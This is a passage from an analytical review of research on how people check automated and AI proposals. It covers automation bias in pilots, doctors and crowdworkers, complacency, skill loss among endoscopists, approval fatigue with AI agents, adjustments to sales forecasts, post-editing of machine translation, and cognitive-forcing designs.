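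Rejecting a Flyways suggestion also does little harm. The suggestion might have shortened a flight by seven minutes, but the dispatcher still has a workable route. The airline licensed the software in January 2021, so it evidently found the accepted third of suggestions useful enough. Rejecting a sound proposal does more harm when the person has no other solution, as with an overload on the grid.

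Some rejections are matters of judgement, like most of the pilots' objections to NASA's conflict-free routes. In Layton's fourth problem, the pilots who rejected the computer's shorter route accepted three extra minutes of flying to stay farther from the storm. Counting such choices as errors would overstate the false rejection rate, and an organisation that pressed people to accept more proposals could reduce caution as well as mistaken rejections.

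There is also evidence that people reject advice because a computer produced it, a tendency known as algorithm aversion. Medical Economics reports that about 75% of studies on the subject have found this aversion, that it can persist after people learn the algorithm is more accurate than they are, and that it is strongest among highly trained experts.

### Are experts harder to mislead?

If experts are more inclined to reject a computer's advice, they might also be less likely to accept bad advice. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) suggest something close to this in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*. Among studies of people working with AI systems that explain their advice, they counted nine that found automation bias and four that did not.

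Five of the studies that found automation bias recruited crowdworkers for tasks in which they had no stake, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Two recruited people with relevant knowledge but gave them a task unlike their usual work. The remaining three tested experts on realistic tasks and, according to Ziadeh and Knoche, found much weaker evidence of bias. All four studies that found no bias also tested experts on realistic tasks. Ziadeh and Knoche conclude that much of the automation bias in earlier research may come from participants who had no reason to check carefully.

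The pattern is suggestive, but the count behind it is unreliable. The list of nine studies includes one twice, and the groups of five, two and three add up to ten. Two studies in those groups are not on the original list. More importantly, counting the studies that did or did not find an effect does not show how large the effect was. Experts are hard to recruit, so studies of experts tend to be small, and a small study can easily miss a real bias. The studies of crowdworkers also more often used predictions about the future, which Ziadeh and Knoche consider more prone to automation bias.

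The experiments described so far do not show experts accepting clearly fewer flawed proposals.

| Who checked | Task | Flawed proposals accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Airline pilots (Layton and colleagues) | Rerouting a flight around storms | 4 of 10 |
| Primary care doctors (Biro and colleagues) | Replying to patients in a simulated inbox | 35–45% sent unedited |
| Physicians (Neely) | Classifying heart sounds with an AI that was always wrong | Up to 42% |
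| Crowdworkers (Beck and colleagues) | Checking emissions figures | About a third, by the estimate above |

The rates come from different tasks and different kinds of flaw, so they cannot be used to rank the groups. Still, experienced professionals can accept a large share of flawed proposals, even when the task resembles their job. The pilots and doctors knew they were in a simulation. They might have been more careful with real passengers and patients, or less careful on an ordinary day with nobody watching.

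The results from Beck and colleagues also suggest that lack of effort isn't the main reason crowdworkers do badly. Participants spent an average of 71 seconds on each of the first three tables and 48 seconds on each of the rest, and a bonus didn't improve their accuracy. They caught most of the errors that anyone could see but missed most of those that required knowledge of the subject. An accountant who specialised in emissions would probably have caught more of these, and would have had no trouble with the BlackBerry table. Expertise would then help because experts know more, even if they trust the AI just as much.

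That advantage disappears when the flaw involves something the expert doesn't know or doesn't think to check. Layton's pilots knew that storms in Texas are unpredictable, but they had less occasion to think about it when they used the automatic version of the software.

AI training may not be enough either. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, physicians trained in AI could choose whether to use a language model's advice. Those whose advice contained planted errors diagnosed less accurately than those whose advice had none.

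In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) showed chest X-rays to radiologists and to physicians with less experience of reading them. Each X-ray came with diagnostic advice, some of it inaccurate. Human experts had written all of the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. The radiologists rated the advice lower when it was labelled as AI, but the other physicians did not. Inaccurate advice made participants' diagnoses less accurate whichever label it carried, so the radiologists' lower opinion of AI advice was a poor guide to how well they would resist its mistakes.

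## Why do people miss errors in proposals, and does it worsen with use?

Too much trust alone cannot explain why people miss errors, because the radiologists had a low opinion of AI and its bad advice still misled them. Researchers have looked for other causes, mainly in what people pay attention to when a computer helps them.

### Watching the instruments less

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people's errors in a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. According to *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, eighty students each flew eight short flights. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick, watched four gauges, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point on a map.

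Half of the students had an aid that announced these events and told them which button to press. The researchers warned this group that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right. The aid failed to announce six out of 100 events and gave wrong instructions for another six.

| | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary events answered correctly (of 88) | 83.0 | 71.9 |
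| Unannounced events missed (of 6) | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| Wrong instructions followed (of 6) | 3.9 | – |
| All events answered correctly (of 100) | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while unaided students missed 3% of the same events. These misses are omission errors. Both groups had the same gauges and the same joystick task, so ordinary inattention can't explain the gap. The unaided students had to keep looking at the instruments, while students with the aid could wait for an announcement.

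Students with the aid also made commission errors, following about two-thirds of its wrong instructions. Nearly a quarter of these students followed all six, and only one followed none.

The aid still improved the total score, adding about 11 correct answers on ordinary events and losing about six on the events where it failed. If people kept making errors at the same rates, and all errors were equally serious, the aid would stop being useful once it failed in about a fifth of events. But both groups rated the task equally difficult and reported equal effort, and the students with the aid were not significantly better at tracking the target.

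### Did they look and ignore what they saw?

A person can follow a wrong instruction because they never looked at the gauge, or because they looked and believed the computer instead. To separate these explanations, Skitka gave 70 other students a written scenario that included both the computer's report and the gauge readings. A pilot hears a bang and smells smoke. The computer reports a fire in engine 1, but the gauges show that engine 1 is normal and engine 2 is failing. The students chose which engine to shut down in 18 versions of the scenario, which varied the stated reliability of each source and the distance to an airport.

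On a scale from −1 to +1, where zero means following the computer as often as the gauges, the students' average score was 0.01. Most students followed whichever source was more reliable. In a similar scenario about a car, the average was −0.01. Skitka concludes that the students in the flight task probably had not looked at the gauges.

That is an inference from two different experiments, since Skitka doesn't report where anyone looked during the flights. The written scenarios also had no time pressure and gave each source's exact reliability, which an operator seldom knows. The average doesn't show that many students leaned one way or the other. The most common scores were equivalent to following one source in 12 of the 18 choices.

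Professionals sometimes have information that contradicts a proposal and fail to use it. Some of the pilots who rerouted flights around thunderstorms had worked out the safer route themselves before choosing the computer's. Some programmers had evidence of a hidden defect and misread it. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested airline pilots in simulated flights and found that they were likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. A pilot who believes a fire warning might see other signs of fire where there are none, or might add them to the memory afterwards. In either case, a pilot asked later whether they had checked would give a misleading answer.

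### The proposal as a starting point

A proposal can also influence which evidence people look for and how they judge it. This resembles anchoring, people's tendency to make estimates close to a number they have just seen. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported an experiment in 1974 in which people watched a rigged wheel of fortune stop at a number, then estimated the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65.

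Any influence from the wheel's number was a mistake, because the number contained no information. An AI's proposal usually does contain information, so a sensible person should give it some weight. Its influence is a bias only if people rely on the proposal more than its accuracy justifies, which is harder to show than influence alone.

The flight-planning experiments provide the closest evidence of anchoring in operators. Pilots and dispatchers judged the alternatives differently when they received a recommendation early, but the difference between the groups of pilots was small enough to have arisen by chance. If anchoring were the main problem, people should also do better when they form their own view first, but the physicians who did so in the heart-sound trial did not. Anchoring is well established in laboratory estimates, but how many of operators' errors it causes remains uncertain.

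### When someone else is also responsible

People may check less because they feel that the computer, or a colleague, is responsible for catching mistakes. In the flight task, students who said that the aid let them hand off responsibility made more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44) and more commission errors (0.66). This doesn't show that the feeling caused the errors, because a student who had stopped watching the gauges might have said afterwards that the aid was responsible for watching them.

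Skitka then tested whether a second person would help. Forty-eight students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs, sharing responsibility for monitoring with a co-pilot. Participants missed an average of 1.85 of six unannounced events and followed an average of 3.25 of six wrong instructions. Pairs did not differ significantly from individuals on either measure.

If two people each missed 31% of the unannounced events independently, both would miss the same event about 10% of the time, so pairs would miss about 0.6 of the six events on average. The co-pilots evidently helped much less than that. They may have been too busy to watch, since they also had 75 multiplication problems to work on, or they may have noticed something and kept quiet. Adding a person did not help in this experiment, but the design doesn't isolate shared responsibility as the reason.

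Simpler laboratory tasks provide more direct evidence. Skitka cites a study in which people looked for brief flashes on a computer screen. They made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone, an effect psychologists call social loafing.

For professionals, the evidence on responsibility is mixed. Mosier and colleagues told some airline pilots that they would be held accountable for their performance, and this had no significant effect. Pilots who felt accountable regardless of what they were told were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors, but this may be because conscientious pilots tend both to feel accountable and to work carefully.

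### A plan that someone else made

People remember things better when they produce them than when they read them. Norman Slamecka and Peter Graf named this the generation effect in 1978. In their experiments, some participants read pairs of related words, such as "rapid" and "fast". Others saw only the first word and the first letter of the second, and had to produce the second word using a rule, such as that the two words were synonyms. Participants who produced the words later remembered them better than those who read them.

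A grid operator who has searched for a switching action might likewise remember which lines were close to their limits and why the other actions failed, which would help if a line tripped an hour later. An operator who approved a proposed action would remember less. However, remembering a word is much simpler than understanding a plan, and people can also become attached to a poor solution they found themselves.

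The evidence for operators is indirect. Pilots in NASA's study answered questions about the traffic more slowly when they had to carry out proposals unchanged, but not when they could modify them. People may therefore keep much of their understanding if they still take part in the decision.

### Why better systems can have worse checkers

People become complacent most readily when they have other things to do. Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), found complacency when manual tasks competed with the automated task for the operator's attention. It affected both novices and experts, and simple practice did not remove it.

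Earlier researchers had treated complacency and automation bias separately. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues link complacency to advice that is missing and automation bias to advice that is wrong. Parasuraman and Manzey argue that the two overlap and that attention is central to both. For example, an operator who has stopped reading the hourly loads could miss an overload that the system failed to announce, and could also approve an action that would cause one.

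In an experiment by Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh (1993), people monitored an automated system while also doing tracking and fuel-management tasks. They detected far fewer of its failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it alternated between high and low. When monitoring was their only task, they detected failures efficiently in both cases. Constant reliability gives people a reason to shift their attention to other tasks, but only if they have other tasks that need it.

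High reliability also makes flaws rare, and people miss rare things more often. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner (2005) asked people to search cluttered images for a target. People missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. People tend to stop searching sooner when they rarely find anything.

Some of these misses were hasty responses rather than failures to see. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff (2007) found that people missed far fewer rare targets when they could correct their last answer. But professionals also miss more targets when they are rare. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added breast X-rays with known diagnoses to the ordinary work of a screening clinic, where cancer is rare. Radiologists missed about 30% of the cancers there, compared with 12% when they read the same X-rays in a session where half of the cases had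 cancer. The study didn't involve AI, so it is evidence about rarity in skilled work rather than about proposals.

Fewer errors can get through even when people detect a smaller share of them. In 1,000 images, the participants in Wolfe's experiment would miss 35 of 500 targets when targets were common and three of ten when they were rare. If AI proposals behaved the same way, a more reliable system would leave fewer undetected flaws even though its checker was worse at finding them. The checker would also contribute less, catching seven flaws instead of 465. Experiments in which half or more of the proposals are flawed, such as the one on emissions figures, probably overestimate how well people would detect flaws in ordinary use.

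### Does more automation make failures worse?

Automation that takes over more of a job might help more when it works and do more harm when it fails. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees have farther to fall. A 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch, Wickens and others found this pattern across 18 experiments. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend that meta-analysis in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* ("DOA" stands for degree of automation).

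Each of the 18 experiments compared at least two degrees of automation. The meta-analysis ranked the degrees within each experiment and correlated that ranking with the ranking of the results. A correlation of +1 means the measure rose with every step up in automation, and −1 means it fell with every step.

| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
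| Performance by hand after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Rated workload | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

Routine performance was clearly better with more automation. The link between more automation and lower workload is weaker than the average suggests, because workload fell in six experiments, showed no relationship in four and rose strongly in two. The correlations measure how consistent the changes were, not how large, because the ranking treated all significant differences alike.

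The meta-analysis also looked at six experiments in which the automation went from helping people understand a situation to choosing what to do, which is the step that matters for proposals. The correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90, and the meta-analysis recommends keeping people involved in choosing actions if they may have to take over. But judging by the results it lists for each experiment, only two of the six measured performance after a breakdown. Those two agree closely, but they are too few to support a general rule.

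Performance after a breakdown also differs from detecting a flawed proposal. People know something is wrong when the automation stops and they have to do the task by hand, but they have to discover for themselves that a proposal is flawed. The meta-analysis counted commission errors as signs of poor situation awareness, for which the average correlation was weaker.

Most of the participants in these studies were students. Jamieson and Skraaning argue that complex technical systems differ in kind from simple ones, so it is unwise to predict performance in a real control room from general models of automation. They tested the lumberjack effect directly in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), in which expert operators carried out realistic tasks in a full-scope nuclear plant simulator. They did not find the predicted trade-offs.

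Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment had too little statistical power, used some unsuitable measures, and gave too little weight to the operators' reports of their own experience. In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered each criticism and kept their sceptical conclusion. A small experiment that finds no effect can't rule one out, but anyone who applies results from students to trained crews has to show that they carry over. Experts may know the plant well enough to recover from a failure that would defeat a novice.

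### Losing the skill to check

"Ironies of Automation", a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, describes a problem that develops more slowly. Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then rely on those people to supervise the automation and take over when it fails. People lose skills they don't use. The first operators of an automated plant may cope because they once ran it by hand, but later operators won't have had that practice.

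Bainbridge also argued that if a computer makes a decision because it can consider more factors than a person can, the person can't properly check the decision by repeating it. They can judge only whether the result looks acceptable. This limit applies even to operators who have kept all their skills.

*Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (Vu, Haase and colleagues, 2025) reviews 52 articles on people working with automation. It reports that people can lose their knowledge of a process through inactivity, which makes it harder to react when the technology fails. It also reports that automation can add to mental workload at first, and that this burden shrinks as people learn the system. The work may therefore come to feel easier while people become less able to take over.

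Some skills fade more than others. Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with various levels of automation. The pilots could still scan instruments and control the aircraft by hand mostly well, even though they seldom practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks that automation normally handles, such as tracking the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising a failed instrument. People need these skills to check a proposal. However, the researchers had no measurements of the pilots from before they flew automated aircraft, so they could not observe the decline directly.

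#### Endoscopists before and after AI

In a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues examined colonoscopies, in which doctors inspect the large bowel with a camera, at four centres in Poland that had introduced AI to mark possible growths on the screen. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after.

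Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. If the decline was real and the AI caused it, even experts can get worse at unaided work within months. Doctors who are used to a marker on the screen might search the rest of the image less actively, much as Skitka's students watched their gauges less.

The study was observational, so other changes could explain the result. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but the patients before and after may have differed in other ways. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, noted that the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382 when those with AI are included, so the doctors may have been more tired or hurried. He was also surprised that doctors with decades of experience would lose skill in three months.

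Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the examinations done with AI, which is also below the 28.4% they had achieved without AI before its introduction. In randomised trials, this kind of AI usually increases detection. Something other than lost skill may therefore have reduced detection in both groups, such as a change in the patients or the heavier schedule, though lost skill could still have contributed.

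A stronger test would give AI to some doctors at random, keep it from others, and later measure how both groups perform without it. The study also concerns an aid that points out places to look, so it doesn't show what happens to people who check complete proposals. They may get even less practice because the computer does more of the work.

#### Approving what AI agents do

Software developers now face a similar problem with AI agents, which carry out many steps and ask for permission along the way. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that supervising agents weakens the abilities needed to supervise them. People who approve one request after another may stop paying attention to them, which the paper calls approval fatigue. Experienced developers trust that an agent will do what its plan says, and assume that code which passes its tests is correct.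 As they become less familiar with the code, they find even simple faults harder to spot.

Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop. Developers may use people's approvals to train later versions of an AI system. If people approve flawed work because they are tired, those versions could produce more of it.

Their position paper draws on other people's studies, which vary in quality. Developers' reports of feeling bored and distant from their code don't measure whether they catch fewer errors. Approval fatigue and loss of skill also call for different responses, because a tired person may recover after a break, while someone who has forgotten how to solve the problem needs practice.

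### What happens to the time saved?

Some of these problems might shrink if people could use the time that proposals save to check more carefully, but that depends on what else fills the time. Physicians in the Boston area saw no more patients after they began using AI scribes. In NASA's simulation at triple traffic, participants with proposals resolved many more conflicts, because more were always waiting. In the lumberjack meta-analysis, three of eight experiments found that people did better on a second task when the main one was more automated, and the other five found no relationship.

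In the Polish centres, the number of colonoscopies rose by about three-quarters after the centres introduced AI. There is no evidence that the AI caused the increase, and a colonoscopy with AI still takes a doctor's full attention. But a busier schedule could produce the same decline as lost skill, so studies of long-term use need to record how many cases people handle.

Filling the time with other work also recreates the conditions in which complacency appears. The operator has several tasks, the automated one seldom goes wrong, and the others need immediate attention.

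In the earlier illustration of checking, an operator who solves each case unaided in six minutes handles ten an hour and gets 4% wrong, which is 0.4 errors an hour. With the two-minute check, the average case takes 2.75 minutes and 2.5% end in an error. If new cases fill all the time saved, the operator handles about 22 an hour and leaves about 0.55 errors. The error rate per case has fallen by more than a third, but the operator leaves more errors per hour and has no spare time. If someone would have had to handle the extra cases anyway, at the unaided error rate, the organisation still makes fewer mistakes overall. But if the heavier load shortened the check to half a minute, with the lower detection rate assumed earlier, 4.4% of cases would end in an error, which is more than the 4% without the proposals.

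## Does adjusting a proposal protect against its errors?

In many of these experiments, people could change a proposal as well as accept or reject it. Changing a proposal may help people catch its errors, because they have to look at it closely to change it sensibly and may notice a flaw they would have missed by simply approving it. But they may also focus on a detail and never ask whether the overall plan makes sense.

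Suppose the grid system recommends opening a breaker at 8:45, but the breaker should stay closed because the action depends on a line that is out for maintenance. The operator thinks 8:45 is too close to the 9:00 overload and changes the time to 8:30. If the operator phones the maintenance crew to ask whether 8:30 suits them, the crew will probably mention the outage. But if the operator only compares the forecast loads at 8:30 and 8:45, the comparison won't reveal the outage, because both forecasts assume that the line is in service. The earlier time will look better, and the operator will carry out the harmful action at 8:30.

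The available evidence is indirect. Pilots who could modify NASA's proposals stayed as aware of the traffic as when they solved conflicts by hand, but that experiment did not measure whether they caught flaws in the proposals. A direct test would plant errors in both the details and the overall plans of proposals, then check whether a group that could adjust the proposals caught more errors than a group that could only accept or reject them.

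A simulation by Biro and colleagues provides some evidence that editing a draft does not protect against its errors. Doctors answering patients' messages edited 55–65% of the flawed drafts but still missed about two-thirds of the errors. If each flawed draft contained one error, they edited at least a fifth of these drafts without fixing the error.

### A small change makes people more willing to use a system

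Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked people to predict how well real high school students had done on a mathematics test. Participants saw nine facts about each student and estimated the student's percentile, the share of students who scored lower. They could also use a statistical model's forecasts, which the researchers told them were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. More accurate forecasts earned participants more money.

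In the first study, 288 people made forecasts for 20 students each. Only 32% chose the model when they had to use its forecasts unchanged. The share rose to 76% when they could change each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and to 73% when they could overrule the model for ten of the students. A second study, with 816 people online, varied how much participants could change the forecasts.

| Largest change allowed | Share who chose the model | Average change by those who chose it |
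|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | – |
| 2 percentiles | 68% | 1.3 percentiles |
| 5 percentiles | 71% | 2.6 percentiles |
| 10 percentiles | 71% | 5.0 percentiles |

People were about as willing to use the model when they could change its forecasts by 2 percentiles as when they could change them by 10. But a change of 1.3 percentiles would have removed less than a tenth of the average error of 17.5 percentiles, even if every change had gone in the right direction.

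Participants who could adjust the model still made more accurate forecasts than those who couldn't, because more of them chose to use it and it forecast better than they did. If the model had been worse than its users, choosing it more often would have made the forecasts less accurate.

The third study shows the effect of adjusting more clearly, because everyone had to use the model in the first round. The researchers randomly assigned 818 people to use the model's forecasts unchanged, adjust them by up to 10 percentiles, or adjust them freely. On average, the adjustments did not correct the model's errors. People who adjusted freely made significantly larger errors than those who used the forecasts unchanged, and people with the 10-percentile limit did about as well as the unchanged model.

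Adjusting the forecasts also seemed to increase people's trust in the model. When participants picked a method for the second round, 30% of those who had been able to adjust the forecasts chose to use them unchanged, compared with 12% of those who had not. Dietvorst and colleagues note that people who could not adjust the forecasts made none of their own, so they never learned how badly they would have done. This may explain part of the difference. Still, an operator who adjusts proposals every day could come to trust the system more without ever testing it.

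These studies measured how willing people were to use an algorithm and how accurate the results were, not whether people detected flawed proposals. Participants also had no information about the students beyond what the model was given. People at work often have extra information, which may make their adjustments more useful.

### What happens when planners adjust sales forecasts

Many companies use software to forecast sales of each product, and planners then adjust the forecasts. Researchers can later compare both versions with actual sales to see whether each adjustment made the forecast more accurate.

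Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, found that planners were much less likely to improve a forecast by raising it than by lowering it. Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, describe the sample as more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies based in Britain: a retailer, a food company, a drug company and a maker of cleaning products. Most of the forecasts came from the retailer, whose planners changed about 10% of them, while planners at the three manufacturers changed about 70% of theirs.

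The table uses figures from an earlier version of the research, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006). It covers the 7,405 forecasts that the manufacturers' planners changed. An adjustment counts as small if it was below the median for its company and direction. Errors are percentages of actual sales.

| Adjustment | Small ones in the right direction | Large ones in the right direction | Median error, before and after | Average error, before and after |
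|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upward | 55% | 74% | 20.2% → 17.6% | 29.1% → 39.6% |
| Downward | 63% | 79% | 20.7% → 15.7% | 46.9% → 26.6% |

Planners who made small upward changes chose the right direction only slightly more often than they would have by chance. Fildes and Goodwin suggest that large changes take some courage, because senior managers may ask about them if they go wrong. Planners therefore tend to make them for good reasons, such as a promotion that the software's forecast leaves out. They make small changes when they are unsure of their information, see a pattern in random sales movements, or want to show that they are doing their job.

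A little algebra shows why small changes of this kind don't help. Suppose actual sales exceed the forecast by e units and the planner raises the forecast by a units. The squared error changes from e² to (e − a)², a difference of

a² − 2ae

If the software is right on average and the planner's change is unrelated to its error, the second term averages zero and the squared error rises by a² on average. If the forecast is typically off by 100 units, its squared error is about 10,000, and random changes of 10 units add 100 to that, or 1%. Such changes waste time but do little harm. Changes based on information the forecast lacks can help much more. If a planner knows that a promotion missing from the forecast will add 300 units, and raises the forecast by 250, the error falls from 300 units to 50.

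Large changes can also do more harm. Even a change in the right direction makes the forecast worse if it is more than twice as large as the original error. At the manufacturers, 34% of upward changes went in the wrong direction, and another 32% went in the right direction but overshot actual sales. Upward changes slightly reduced the median error, but the worst of them were so far off that they raised the average error. Fildes and colleagues attribute the mistaken increases to a general bias towards optimism.

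Fildes and Goodwin calculate that allowing planners only to lower forecasts would have reduced the average error by over 20 percentage points, instead of 3.6. This seems to overstate the benefit, because the figures in the table give a gain of about 20 points on the forecasts planners lowered, but only about 9 points across all the forecasts they changed.

Planners also left some very poor forecasts alone. The manufacturers' unchanged forecasts had an average error of 60.5%, while repeating the previous month's sales would have given an average error of 37.5%. The median error was lower for the software's forecasts (13.6% compared with 22.2%), so a few very bad forecasts probably raised the average. The planners missed these even though they changed most of the forecasts they received.

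The retailer's planners appeared to do much worse, as their upward changes raised the average error from 32% to 65%. However, Fildes and Goodwin found that these planners were often estimating how much stock would prevent a shortage, not how much customers would probably buy. A change that looks like a mistake may therefore serve a different goal.

#### Later research on forecasts

Later studies support the difference between upward and downward changes more consistently than the benefit of large ones. In *Forecast value added in demand planning* (2025), Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Adjustments typically improved accuracy for just over half of the products. Downward changes usually helped, particularly large ones, while upward changes were more likely to make forecasts worse. They found only weak evidence that planners made good use of information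 the software lacked.

Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Imdahl (2022), in *Evaluating human behaviour in response to AI recommendations for judgemental forecasting*, studied how planners at a large European retailer adjusted AI forecasts, using data on 30 million forecasts. Large upward adjustments were more common than large downward ones but were often inaccurate. On average, the planners' adjustments did not improve accuracy.

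Promotions are a good reason to change a forecast, but planners often change it too much. *Service-level anchoring in demand forecasting* (Fahimnia, Tan and Tahirov, 2024) cites one study in which such changes were frequently so large that they reduced accuracy, and another in which people misread forecasts from models designed for promotions and adjusted them excessively. A planner who adds the effect of a promotion to a forecast that already includes it counts the promotion twice. Such double counting could become more common as AI systems use more of the information that planners used to add.

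*Human Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction* (Revilla, Saenz and Seifert, 2023), a field experiment in retail, found that people improved AI forecasts most when the forecasts looked far ahead and uncertainty was low. They helped least with short-term forecasts under high uncertainty. This may be because people have more random movements to react to when sales are hard to predict.

Planners can improve a forecast without fully recognising what is wrong with it, because moving the number halfway to the correct value removes half of the error. But if the grid operator adjusts a proposal by opening the wrong breaker fifteen minutes earlier, the action is still wrong.

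### Editing a machine translation

Translators often work from a machine's draft, a practice called post-editing. Researchers have compared this with translating from scratch by measuring time, the number of keystrokes or changes, and mental effort, for example by rating how complex the edits are. *Time Is Effort* (2025), a paper about tools that correct grammar, cites studies from 2009 to 2013 in which post-editing improved both productivity and translation quality.

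Those studies used older translation systems, but *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) cites newer evidence that post-editing makes translators more productive without reducing quality. In the paper's own study, 24 professionals edited Italian or Dutch machine translations of the same 64 English documents. Their speed depended more on the individual translator than on whether the software highlighted suspected errors. The study had no group that translated from scratch, so it doesn't show how much time the drafts saved.

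Translation is an unusually favourable case for light adjustment. The source text determines what the translation should say, and usually in what order, so the draft is unlikely to have the wrong overall plan. The translator can also compare the draft with the source sentence by sentence. A grid operator has no equivalent text that shows the right switching action.

*Beyond Human-Only* (2024) reports that post-editing reduced errors in both weaker and stronger drafts, whether a person or a program did it. The passages changed by people and by the program overlapped more when the draft was poor, probably because its errors were more obvious. But the researchers compared only total errors before and after editing, because it was hard to tell automatically whether an editor had fixed a particular error, so an editor who fixed five errors and introduced two would get the same result as one who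 fixed three and introduced none.

Editors' knowledge of the subject also affects the result. Minder, Mestivier and Kübler (2026), in *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, tested three commercial systems, DeepL, eTranslation and Systran, on summaries of research papers about language technology. Four translators and linguists and 16 specialists in the field edited the French drafts. The researchers encouraged the specialists to work on their own papers. The two groups' edited texts differed significantly, particularly in fluency and the accuracy of technical terms.

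Both groups edited 24 of the drafts. These averaged 175 words before editing, 177 after the translators edited them and 196 after the specialists did. The specialists may have added information they knew was missing, while the translators seem to have stayed closer to the draft. Length is only a rough guide to how much an editor changed, since an editor can replace every word without making a text longer.

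Closeness to a proposal is easier to measure when the proposal is a number. In Dietvorst and colleagues' first study, people who saw a model's forecasts and could adjust them freely ended up an average of 8 percentiles from the model's forecasts, compared with 19 for people who made their own forecasts without seeing the model's. This resembles anchoring, and it improved the forecasts because the model was more accurate than the participants. If the proposal were flawed, the same tendency would preserve the flaw.

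### When is an edit evidence of a check?

An edit is evidence that the person checked what they needed to know to make it. The table gives examples for the proposal to open a breaker at 8:45.

| What the operator does | What it is evidence of |
|---|---|
| Changes the time to 8:30 out of habit | The operator read the proposed time |
| Changes the time to 8:30 after simulating the action at both times | The operator tested the action against the limits in the model |
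| Changes the time to 8:30 after asking when the maintenance crew starts | The operator looked for information outside the system |
| Chooses another breaker because the plan relies on a line that is out | The operator examined the plan and found the flaw |
| Approves the proposal unchanged | The operator may have checked everything or nothing |

The first three edits look the same in a log that records only the final time. A written reason would help to tell them apart, but companies may not record reasons well. In a survey by Fildes and Goodwin, 69% of companies said they recorded why planners changed forecasts, but none of the four companies that the researchers observed did so effectively.

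Counting edits can make checking look much more effective than it is. Suppose two out of 100 proposals give the wrong time for a sound action and three recommend a harmful action. An operator changes the time in 20 proposals, including all five flawed ones. This fixes the two wrong times, but the three harmful actions still go ahead. If the organisation counts every flawed proposal the operator edited as a caught error, it will report a detection rate of 100%, even though the operator corrected only 40% of the flawed proposals.

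Letting people make small changes might even lead them to reject fewer flawed proposals. Someone with a vague doubt about a plan can change a detail and feel they have dealt with the doubt. Beck and colleagues found that people rejected fewer suggestions when they had to supply a correction, so the choices a system offers can affect how often people reject its proposals. Operators who can adjust a proposal therefore still need an easy way to reject it, and a reason to ask whether the action should happen at all before they decide when it should happen.

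## Which ways of arranging the check catch more errors, and at what cost?

One way to get operators to ask whether an action should happen at all is to withhold the proposal until they have thought about the problem. In other arrangements, the computer points out flaws in the operator's own solution, shows several options, tests the proposal by simulation, or sends only doubtful proposals to a person. All of these add back some of the work that the proposal was meant to save, except sending only doubtful proposals, which saves more.

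### Thinking first, seeing the proposal second

Medical researchers use the term cognitive forcing for steps, such as checklists and pauses, that interrupt a quick judgement and make a person think the case through. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such steps on 199 people recruited online. Participants saw a picture of a meal and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with one lower in carbohydrates but similar in flavour. A simulated AI proposed replacements and estimated how well each would work. For a quarter of the meals, it failed to recognise the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and proposed replacing a different one.

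Some participants had to choose a replacement before seeing the AI's proposal, and could then change their answer. Others saw the proposal only if they clicked a button, and a third group had to wait 30 seconds for it. For comparison, some saw the proposal at once and some had no AI. The table shows how often participants picked the right ingredient to remove.

| | All meals | Meals where the AI was wrong |
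|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| Proposal shown at once | 56% | 8% |
| Proposal with one of the three forcing steps | 57% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, the forcing steps more than tripled the share of right answers, and fewer people removed the ingredient the AI had wrongly picked (48% instead of 64%). But participants given these steps still did much worse than those who had no AI. The three steps did not differ significantly from one another, so a short wait may work about as well as having to answer first.

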